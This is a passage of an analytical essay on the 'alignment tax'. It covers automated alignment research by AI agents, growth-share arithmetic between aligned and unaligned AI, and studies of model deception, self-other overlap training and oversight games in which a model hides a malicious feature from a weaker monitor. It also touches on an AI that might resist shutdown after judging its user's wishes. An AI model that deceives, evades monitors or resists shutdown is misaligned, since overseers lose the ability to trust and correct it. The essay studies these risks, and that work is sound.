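For each failure, four agents surveyed the research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agent then read the others' results and tried again. The agents could not train on test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The averaging method made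 the overall score zero if the model failed to improve on any one benchmark.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks helped the gains carry over to new ones. When one team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but closed only 2% on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

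Chen and his co-authors also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and his co-authors therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for humans to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

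Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the processors they trained on, while eight hours of one person's time would cost $1,200. For research of this kind, the labour part of the development tax has already become very small.

In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Opus 4.8. This is closer to Cotton-Barratt's scenario, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That figure probably overstates the agent's efficiency, because the agent targeted only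 the ten failures used in the test, while the released model's training had to cover others as well. The early version had also already received some training on alignment-relevant data.

Cheap research doesn't necessarily mean a low performance tax. Chen and his co-authors rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their test could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but if the training had no effect and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The cases weren't fully independent, since several used the same original model, but some performance tax probably remained, at least in these small models.

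The experiment also didn't compare the cost of aligning successive generations of models, so it can't show that the tax is falling. Agents at $4 an hour can work on capability too, and the growth penalty depends on which kind of research benefits more. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try many ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and studying these would take many long runs. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. The first version of the paper was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

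### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that automation will work as well on the rest of alignment research. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and adjust, because what they want is usually easy to measure. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do something terrible once deployed, and they can't safely deploy it to find out. They have to judge this from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

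AI agents trained on human approval would learn to produce research that looks right to humans. The mistakes left in their work would tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share training data and weights may also repeat one another's mistakes, so a hundred studies might provide much less evidence than they seem to. Later research or experience exposes errors like these in most fields, but in alignment, a misaligned system might be in use before anyone discovers them.

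Bowkis and colleagues also expect the work to get harder to check as AI improves, because agents will produce more complicated research and a misaligned system will have more strategies available. This is their main disagreement with Cotton-Barratt, who expects the advantage of capability research to fade once AI understands safety deeply. Chen's experiment doesn't settle the question, because the team chose problems that benchmarks can score.

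An undetected alignment error could immediately reduce the aligned side's resource share by as much as decades of slow growth would. Suppose the aligned side seems to hold 99% of resources, but a tenth of its systems are misaligned. Its true share is then 89%, and the odds are about 8 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. A 5-point growth penalty would take 50 years to lower the odds that much. A low measured tax could therefore be misleading if developers achieved it by trusting systems that they hadn't aligned.

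### A bounded loss can still be large

Even if the optimists are right and the penalty fades fast enough to keep the loss bounded, the loss could still be large. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, disagreed about a similar inference in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Christiano had argued that if people care less about the long-term future than unaligned AI does, the AI gains a one-time advantage but the basic dynamics don't change.

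Dai called this "too glib". If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could deprive them of "much of the potential value of the universe". He also doubted that the advantage would come only once. An AI that defers to its users' short-term wishes may keep repeating their mistakes, while an unaligned AI plans ahead and exploits them.

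Christiano replied that he too worried about people who didn't understand or care about the long-term future, particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time. He said this probably belonged on his list of ways the assumption could fail. On the second point, he said that by short-term wishes he meant something like wanting to acquire influence and stay in control of it. An AI could serve that wish with long-term plans of its own. Neither gave a figure for the one-time loss.

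The odds formula can supply one. This table gives the final share for several cumulative penalties, all of them finite.

| Total cumulative penalty | Final share, starting from 99% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 89% | 48% |
| 1 | 97% | 77% | 27% |
| 2.3 | 91% | 47% | 9% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.04% | 0.005% |

The third row corresponds to Christiano's example of humans who save only a tenth of their resources. Aligned AI that starts with 99% of resources loses about eight percentage points to this one-time advantage, while aligned AI that starts with half loses 41. Even eight points is a large loss if the total is everything that anyone could ever do with the universe.

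Cotton-Barratt's range of possible peaks gives a similar spread of outcomes. Suppose the aligned side starts with 99% of resources, and the tax stays at its peak while unaligned resources double ten times, then vanishes. If aligned actors have to spend 0.1% as much on safety as on capability, they still have 99% afterwards. If they have to spend equal amounts on the two, they grow half as fast as their rivals and end with 76%. If they have to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capability, they hardly grow and end with 9%. A slower passage through the peak could be much better or worse than this, depending on how fast unaligned resources grow in the meantime.

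Christiano's suggestion that a majority could take back what it lost also depends on how much the aligned side has left. With 91% of the world's resources, it might be able to take about nine-tenths of what the unaligned side owns, which would bring it back to 99%. An aligned side that had fallen from 50% to 9% would be the minority, and its rivals would be the ones able to tax or confiscate.

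## The view that alignment costs nothing or pays for itself

Some researchers think the alignment tax could be negative, because the techniques that make a system safe may also make it more useful. AE Studio, a company that does both client work and alignment research, argued for this possibility in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). The company promotes research that it thinks could produce a negative tax, and its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, has written that it intends to start its own alignment businesses.

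### AE Studio's case

AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers want. The best alignment technique would therefore be one that developers adopt for selfish reasons, and a negative alignment tax would give them such a reason. The best case AE Studio can imagine is a technique that would remove the danger and improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

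Its main example is training on human feedback, which steers a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed this to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading laboratories all adopted it, and AE Studio thinks they did so mostly because it made their models better at tasks and conversation. GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the raw version trained only to continue text. AE Studio also quotes Anthropic researchers who reported in 2022 that such training improved their large models.

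A second example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. AE Studio believes that OpenAI rewarded each step of this reasoning instead of only the final answer, and that this made o1 both safer and better at solving problems, with a fourfold gain on a hard test of jailbreak resistance. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way. AE Studio cites earlier experiments with the same result, but in narrower settings.

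AE Studio is most excited about what it calls prosocial designs. Human brains may run fairly simple algorithms for empathy and for working out what other people think. An AI with similar algorithms might be less inclined to hurt anyone, and it might also cooperate better, which would make it more useful. AE Studio calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic". It also doubts that training on human feedback will keep working as AI becomes more capable.

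### The best unaligned rival

GPT-4-base is a poor stand-in for an unaligned competitor, because a developer who didn't care about safety would still train on human feedback but would tell raters to reward only helpfulness. One commenter doubted that this would make the model less capable and thought it would probably help, since users already complain about refusals. Similarly, an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of a plan before acting may do better than one that acts at once, but checking whether the plan is ethical as well as effective takes slightly longer than checking only whether it will work.

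Rosenblatt replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, depending on how developers use them, while others inherently improve both. He put human feedback in the second group and argued that it changed GPT-4 far more than refusals did. That is probably right, but a rival who rewards only helpfulness would get most of the same change.

Another commenter said that training with human feedback doesn't always make a system safe. Developers can use it to build a spam filter or a system that writes spam people fall for, and the commenter thought the spam writer was easier to build. AE Studio answered that without this training, widely used models might tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or bombs. That is a good reason to do the training, but it doesn't make the trained model grow faster than its rivals.

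Alignment work that makes a model more productive can still leave a laboratory behind a rival that spent the same money on something better. Suppose a laboratory spends a million dollars on alignment and its model becomes 2% more productive, but the same million spent on faster chips would have added 3%. The laboratory is then 1% behind a rival that bought the chips. A commenter made this point without the numbers. Rosenblatt thought the discussion risked becoming a dispute about definitions, and said his claim was that alignment techniques might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. If so, the objection fails for those techniques, but he offered no figures.

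A further commenter separated three things that people call the alignment tax:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) than the nearest dangerous one
- how much harder transformative AI is to build, on average, if it has to be safe than if any kind will do
- how much the effort spent on alignment detracts from AI's general usefulness

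Alignment research can make AI more useful overall while dangerous AI remains easier to build than safe AI. In that case, the tax on usefulness is negative, but the two taxes on difficulty are positive. The commenter thought AE Studio was too hasty in calling this situation optimistic. AE Studio agreed that useful alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. It hoped for techniques so powerful that anyone who wanted the most capable AI would choose them over equally effective methods without the safety.

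The growth penalty δ should be measured against the best unaligned rival, which can use any public technique and drop whatever slows it down. An aligned model's better performance than an untrained model is therefore weak evidence that δ is negative. Whether δ is negative depends on whether a rival could copy the useful part of a technique and leave out the safety.

A commenter argued that an agent pursuing one goal will achieve less of it if it must also serve another, which suggests that an unaligned rival could always do better. Rosenblatt replied that developers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on this. That removes the conflict inside the agent, but the agent will still turn down profitable frauds, while an unaligned agent can cooperate or cheat, whichever benefits it more. For aligned agents to outcompete unaligned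 ones, caring about others would have to make an agent easier to trust, or better at cooperating than one that only calculates its own advantage.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio tested one of its prosocial ideas in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to reduce deception in language models by making them represent themselves and other people more similarly. They were inspired by evidence that unusually altruistic people show more of this overlap in their brains.

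The researchers told each model a story in which it and a burglar called Bob both want to steal a valuable object. Only the model knows which of two rooms holds that object and which holds a cheap one, and Bob asks it to recommend a room. They count it as deception if the model recommends the room with the cheap object.

The researchers wrote pairs of training sentences that differed only in who was acting. One sentence cast the model as a would-be thief who had to suggest a room to itself, and the other cast Bob as the thief and had the model suggest a room to him. They then adjusted the model so that its internal activity at one chosen layer was more similar for the two sentences. They trained each model five times and tested each result on 250 versions of the story. To check whether the training reduced capability, they used MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and problem-solving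 scored out of ten.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After | MT-Bench score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training also eliminated deception by the two larger models in a new story about a treasure hunt, but Mistral still deceived its opponent more than 99% of the time. The method could make a model lose track of the difference between itself and others. On a test of where someone named Bob believes an object is, the two smaller models kept their perfect scores, and the largest model's score fell from 100% to 95%.

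This is a large reduction in deception for a small loss in performance, but not a negative tax. Mistral's gain on MT-Bench was smaller than the variation between training runs, and the two larger models lost about 5% of their scores. Honesty is also a disadvantage within the story, because a model that tells Bob the truth gives up the object it was trying to get, which is a small-scale growth penalty. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that such simple stories may not represent complex, real-world tasks, where a reputation for honesty might bring some benefit.

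### Claims from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's best evidence comes from a change in how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training models to give as much safe help as possible instead of either complying fully or refusing. The reward for an answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. The team compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise identical versions of a model, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers safer when a request could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and made the model more helpful overall.

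OpenAI had clearly found a way to make its models safe with less loss of helpfulness, but both versions had safety training, and neither resembled a rival rewarded for helpfulness alone. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over answers they had graded safe, so an unsafe answer that a customer would have preferred didn't count. In one example, the older model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, whereas GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested safety standards and qualified supervision. A professional planning a legitimate display would have found o3's answer more useful.

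Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, claim that models can learn safety and general reasoning together. They had open models write structured notes on harmful and harmless requests, covering each request's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best response. They then trained the models on these notes and on reasoning based on them, before the usual training in following instructions. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25% to 5%, while the average score on general tests rose from 70% to 77%.

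This apparent negative tax may not come from the safety training, because three-quarters of the prompts were harmless and extra practice on these could have raised the general scores on its own. A tougher comparison is with a model that skipped the new stage and learned only general tasks, from reasoning written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model scored 77.6%, while the safety-trained model scored 78.2% after similar general training. The difference is about 13 questions out of 2,100, which is within sampling error.

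In the same comparison at 4 billion parameters, the safety-trained model led by seven points. But when Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning data for ordinary fine-tuning instead, in a related experiment, nearly all of the gain disappeared. The extra training stage seems to have mattered most, and a rival could run that stage on harmless material alone.

Removing the notes on consequences lowered the model's scores on general tests by more than ten points, which is the paper's evidence that safety and usefulness are linked. This suggests that thinking about consequences makes a model more capable, but not that the model has to care about them, since a swindler also benefits from thinking ahead.

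Other researchers claim that the alignment tax is roughly zero. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), training cut a small model's deception by 77.6% on one dialogue task without a significant loss of performance. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports a method that blocks over 98% of jailbreaks and preserves or improves scores in areas such as mathematics and coding. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), researchers at Duke University and Amazon found that rewarding correct answers to checkable problems could improve reasoning without eroding existing safeguards. An aligned developer could therefore use one of its rivals' main methods without redoing its safety work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic texts to a model's early training had only a marginal effect on capability.

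*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) goes further and calls the tax a design choice. Its evidence is that the tax disappeared between two generations of Qwen models, which it attributes to better training data. But *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the tax in one model with 4 billion parameters depended heavily on the task. After preference training, the model was about as good as before at extracting information but much worse at a routing task. An average over many tasks could hide such a loss.

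Most of these comparisons are with an earlier version of the same model or with another safety method, and they are too coarse to distinguish no tax from a small one. The finding about extracting information, for example, rules out only changes of more than five points. If a five-point drop meant a 5% loss of output (a big assumption), the penalty could still be as high as one point a year at 20% growth. The evidence makes a large tax on current models look avoidable, but it doesn't show that the tax is negative.

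### When rivals copy the useful part

Suppose that aligned and unaligned AI each hold half of all resources and grow at 20% a year. Alignment researchers then discover a technique that makes a system 10% more productive, which raises its growth rate to 22%. How the aligned share changes depends on how much of the technique the unaligned AI can use.

| What the rival can do | Growth penalty, in points a year | Aligned share after 50 years |
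|---|---|---|
| Cannot get the benefit without the safety | −2 | 73% |
| Copies the benefit after 5 years; safety costs nothing | −2 for 5 years, then 0 | 52.5% |
| Copies the benefit at once; safety costs nothing | 0 | 50% |
| Copies the benefit at once; safety costs 1% of output | 0.22 | 47% |

If the rival copies the useful part after five years, the cumulative penalty stops at −0.1. The aligned side keeps its gain of 2.5 percentage points but gains nothing more. In the last row, aligned AI grows at 21.78% a year, which is faster than before the discovery, so alignment research has made it more productive. But the unaligned side now grows at 22%, so the aligned share will eventually fall to zero if both sides keep growing.

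Only a benefit that can't be separated from the safety produces a lasting advantage. With such a benefit, even an aligned side that started with 10% of resources would catch up in about 110 years. In practice, many rivals that didn't care about safety would adopt the whole technique sooner to make money, and their systems would become aligned as a side effect. If a fifth of the unaligned side did this, the odds would rise from 1 to 1.5, the same increase the two-point advantage produces in 20 years.

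AE Studio is mainly hoping for this kind of conversion, and the laboratories' adoption of human feedback is a partial precedent. But conversion works on careless developers, not on an AI that already has its own goals. An AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips has no reason to give up that goal to grow faster. AE Studio's hope therefore depends on finding such techniques before unaligned AI controls many resources of its own.

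### Paying for trustworthy AI

Even if a rival can copy everything useful, customers may prefer a system they can trust. AE Studio's follow-up essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, predicts that aligned AI will become the competitive choice once reliability has commercial value. It compares alignment to the F-16, a fighter plane whose designers insisted on keeping it light even though military leaders thought this naive. Air forces around the world bought the plane because it performed better, not because they shared the designers' theories.

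The comparison also illustrates the problem, since any air force that could buy the plane got the same advantage. Several of the essay's ten examples of alignment helping performance illustrate it too. One is a search method that improves models' planning by having them combine and refine their own answers, which a rival could use too. Another averages a model's weights from before and after human-feedback training to preserve abilities the training would otherwise damage, which reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative.

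AE Studio also wants governments to reward companies that adopt the best alignment methods, with computing credits, grants or preference in public contracts. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging less to cover aligned systems. These incentives could make δ negative even if safety remained expensive.

Suppose again that the unaligned side grows at 20% a year and the aligned side at 19%, because it spends 5% of its output on safety. If customers pay 8% more for the aligned side's output, it takes in 21.6 units per 100 units of resources and keeps 20.6 after the same safety spending. Its growth penalty is then −0.6 points a year, and if it starts with half of all resources, it has 57% after 50 years. With a 3% premium, the penalty is 0.4 points and its share falls to 45% over the same period. The aligned side breaks even at a premium of 5%.

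But customers have to be able to tell which systems are aligned. If an unaligned firm can pass as trustworthy and charge the same 8% premium, it grows at 21.6% while the aligned firm grows at 20.6%. The aligned share then falls to 38% after 50 years, the same as if customers paid no premium.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found signs that competition for customers can push models away from honesty. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In nine out of ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, such as making false claims about a product, the misbehaviour became more likely. When real people compared one model's sales pitches from before and after training, they preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

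The experiment doesn't show that dishonesty sold the products. The share of that model's pitches containing misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain most of the improvement, so an honest seller could probably have copied nearly all of it. In the one exception, the same model won more engagement on social media while spreading less disinformation. Still, the people who compared the sales pitches were asked only which one would make them more likely to buy. Buyers would pay a premium for honesty only if they could check for it, through audits or some other means, and the cost of those checks would be part of the alignment tax.

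The benefit of a price premium also depends on who pays it. The 8% example assumes that the customers belong to neither side. If they already belong to the aligned side, the premium only moves money within that side, and their choice helps mainly by keeping business away from unaligned firms. A government subsidy has the same limitation unless some of the money comes from taxing unaligned firms. An unaligned AI that owns factories and power plants may not need human customers.

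## The view that the tax persists or rises

Pessimists about the alignment tax make two separate claims: that the tax has a floor, so aligned AI will always grow a little more slowly than unaligned AI however good alignment techniques become, and that the tax rises as AI becomes more capable. A floor could be so low that it takes thousands of years to matter, but a rising tax could matter within decades. The arguments for a floor are mostly about what people want from an aligned system, while the arguments for a rising tax are about how hard it is to check an AI's work.

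### Settings that trade speed for safety

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, argues that any AGI will have something like a dial that its owner can turn towards safety or capability. Some testing improves a system, but past a certain point, more testing takes staff and computers away from building the next one. A system that waits for people to study and understand its plans gets less done than one that acts at once. Withholding money, extra computers or unrestricted internet access makes a system safer but less capable. So does making it follow the letter and spirit of the law, because it will sometimes reject an action that would have worked very well.

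Byrnes thinks these trade-offs are inevitable, so he objects when researchers drop a proposal because it has such a dial. He doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. He would reject a proposal outright only if safe AI could never do some things that unsafe AI can, however much extra time and money it had, and if it were also too weak to help with safety research. For any other proposal, he asks how large the tax is.

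Some of these restrictions may not last. An owner can relax the limits on money and internet access as a system proves reliable. Human approval is harder to give up because it is part of how people stay in control. An unaligned AI working for itself does not have to wait for approval. Approval is also expensive. Chen and colleagues gave rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, one minute of human checking for each hour of an agent's work would cost $2.50, or 38% of the combined bill.

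### Deferring to people who plan badly

Wei Dai thinks that corrigibility conflicts with long-run competitiveness. A corrigible AI respects people's judgement by letting them correct it or shut it down. In his exchange with Paul Christiano about *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Dai imagined playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might see his opponent taking up better positions, but he could respond only by handing every move to an AI of his own that played simply to win. An AI that respected his ideas about how to win would lose. Similarly, the owner of an aligned AI might not realise that a resource, such as a technology that takes years to develop, is valuable until an unaligned rival already has it.

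Dai also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. When Christiano argued that his kind of AI would be safe, the preferences seemed narrow, such as wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday. When he argued that it would be competitive, they seemed broad enough to include wanting to gain influence.

Christiano replied that the narrow versions were only a step in training. The AI that people used would learn from a smarter AI, whose judgment of which resources are valuable would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know. It would find good moves by whatever procedure an unaligned rival used, so it wouldn't need to watch the rival and copy them. It would also follow the preferences its user would have on reflection. If the user expected the rival's resources to turn out more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same ones. Christiano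 allowed that he might be skipping steps or missing something.

If this works, an AI gives up almost nothing by deferring to its user, because the user can accept a good plan without having thought of it. But the AI then has to judge correctly what the user would want on reflection. Someone in the same discussion asked what would happen if the AI decided, perhaps wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. It might then resist being switched off. Christiano said that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases as a precaution. That seems sensible, but a user who insists on a working off switch and a right of veto will sometimes use them by mistake. Dai's argument therefore gives a reason to expect some minimum alignment tax, though neither he nor Christiano estimated its size.

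### Values that win by growing

Even an AI that perfectly served good values might lose to one with different values, a possibility the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes the work, the values that direct it and the things those values favour. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values favour. Carlsmith is sure that humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI as workers. Human values could still compete if they directed the AI's work, unless the values themselves were a handicap.

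His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goals are to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. Locusts that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't do this, because it would want the galaxy for paperclips. It could also agree with its rivals not to waste galaxies in a race. Locusts have no reason to agree to this, because they want to burn the galaxy.

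A 1% advantage in speed has a different effect from a growth penalty of one point a year. If locusts and their rivals spread into separate regions of space, the volume each reaches is proportional to the cube of its speed, so the locusts get about 3% more, however long the expansion lasts. If they race for the same galaxies from the same starting point, the locusts reach all of them first. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics of space colonisation, which would determine how much the advantage matters.

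He also lists more ordinary handicaps. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, spend resources protecting fragile human bodies, or stop to reflect when a rival would press on. They may also use resources to keep their values from changing over time, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.

During questions, Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair because he could choose the rival from every possible value system, while a particular unaligned AI might have scruples or weaknesses. His argument gives a reason to expect the alignment tax to stay above some minimum relative to the most competitive values that actually arise, and nobody knows what those will be. He also thinks a future run by locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, since they would need enough intelligence to build spaceships and might be conscious.

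### Why checking could get more expensive

The alignment tax could rise because AI gets cheaper and faster while human checking of its work does not. Suppose human checking adds $1 to every $100 of AI work. If the price of the same AI work halves every two years and the checking still costs $1, the tax rises from 1% of the total cost to 50% in about 13 years. If unaligned resources grow at 20% a year, an aligned side that starts with 99% of all resources would hold only half after about 36 years. If the tax stayed at 1%, this would take about 2,300 years.

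This example assumes that each piece of work takes as long to check as before, but more capable systems may produce work that is harder to follow, so that a checker needs more time or has to break it into smaller parts. If a more capable system could do more damage, its owners may also want to rule out rarer failures. A checker has to examine 44 random cases to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one case in ten, and about 4,600 for a failure that occurs in one case in a thousand. Both numbers assume that the checker recognises the failure when it appears.

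A checker much less capable than an AI system may not recognise the system's misbehaviour. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play games in which one model tried to get away with something, such as hiding a malicious feature in a program, and another tried to stop it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 rating points stronger than the original overseer, a gap that would give the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning a simple contest. The estimates assume the best number of steps in a chain of checks, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Even so, the estimated success rates ranged from about 9% to 52% across the four games, and they generally fell as the gap widened. The highest rate was for judging a debate,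 where random guessing would succeed half the time.

In three of the four games, the best number of steps rose as the gap widened. Each extra step presumably takes resources, so a wider gap would make checking more resource-intensive as well as less reliable. But Engels and colleagues measured success rather than resource use, and their models were only role-playing. They also found games in which extra intelligence helped the overseer more than its opponent, so it may be possible to design checks that get easier as both sides improve.

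### Code review at one company

The best evidence on what happens when AI produces more than humans can check comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted per engineer each month. The company did not limit developers' use of commercial AI tools.

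The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests and logs of who used AI and when. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the gain was about 46% on the main estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The company's total output grew much more, and its reviewers couldn't keep up.

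| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer doubled. On these figures, human reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, they would have had to do almost twice as much again. So the company avoided most of the increase in human checking by doing less of it per change and using automated review instead.

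Quality did not obviously drop. The company accepted about the same proportion of changes as before, and the proportion that undid earlier changes did not rise. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. But He and colleagues note that their measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code became harder to maintain. Either much of the lost human review added little, or its absence will cause problems later.

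Other projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers writing the same number of comments on far more code would produce roughly this drop. In another sample of open-source work, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

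Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human checkers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

Code review is only a rough guide to the alignment tax. Reviewers mostly look for bugs, and an unaligned firm wants working software too, so it would do some of the same review. These studies also suggest that developers may respond to a rising tax by skipping checks. The growth penalty would then stay low, but the aligned side would lose share because more misaligned systems might go undetected.

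### Letting AI do the checking

AI can do some of the checking. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could talk to an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the assistant alone or people without it. Today's assistants are far more capable, so they can presumably help with harder tasks, though their mistakes may also be harder to spot.

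If AI does the checking, the price of checking falls along with the price of the work, and the tax can stop rising, though it may not disappear. A developer who always spends one unit of computing on checks for every twenty units of work has a constant tax of just under 5% of total computing. The tax would fall further only if checkers became more efficient relative to the systems they check. AI checkers might also share those systems' blind spots, as Bowkis and colleagues warned about automated alignment research.

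Bodkin and colleagues think AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it is adequate. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of a laboratory's work and question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain the work without AI supplying the answers. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they could.

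Random audits could keep part of the effort of checking from rising with output. If the staff don't understand a quarter of a laboratory's work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they don't understand, whether the laboratory produces a thousand pieces or a million. But most of the effort takes place outside the audit meetings, because the staff have to understand everything that an auditor might ask about. The audits are also better at finding a widespread problem than a single disastrous mistake. No laboratory has yet tried them, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could push laboratories to weaken them.

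### Scruples and restraint

Refusing to cheat may put an aligned AI at little disadvantage if other people punish cheating. Byrnes compares the alignment tax with ordinary taxes. Evading a tax may require hiring clever lawyers, risking prison or moving to a barge in the ocean, which may be worthwhile to avoid an 80% tax but not a 0.1% tax. An unaligned AI that breaks the law faces similar expenses and risks, which reduce its advantage. Christiano also expects people's other preferences to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he isn't confident of this. Carlsmith is more worried. He points out that people have only about a century of evidence that liberal societies compete well, and that more ruthless arrangements might do better.

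The aligned side can also restrain its rivals instead of outgrowing them. If its growth penalty is one percentage point a year, it can keep its share steady by taking 1% of the unaligned side's resources each year. An aligned side with 99% of the world's resources should have enough resources to do this. If enforcement used 0.1% of its output and unaligned resources grew at 20% a year, the growth penalty would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

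Safety rules are difficult to enforce on rivals who are hard to find. A commenter on Byrnes's argument said that safety settings are most useful when outsiders can verify them, since nobody can enforce a rule if they can't detect violations. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that enforcement could ever be complete, because people could build AGI secretly in a basement or on a military base. He therefore thinks that a low alignment tax and enforcement work best together.

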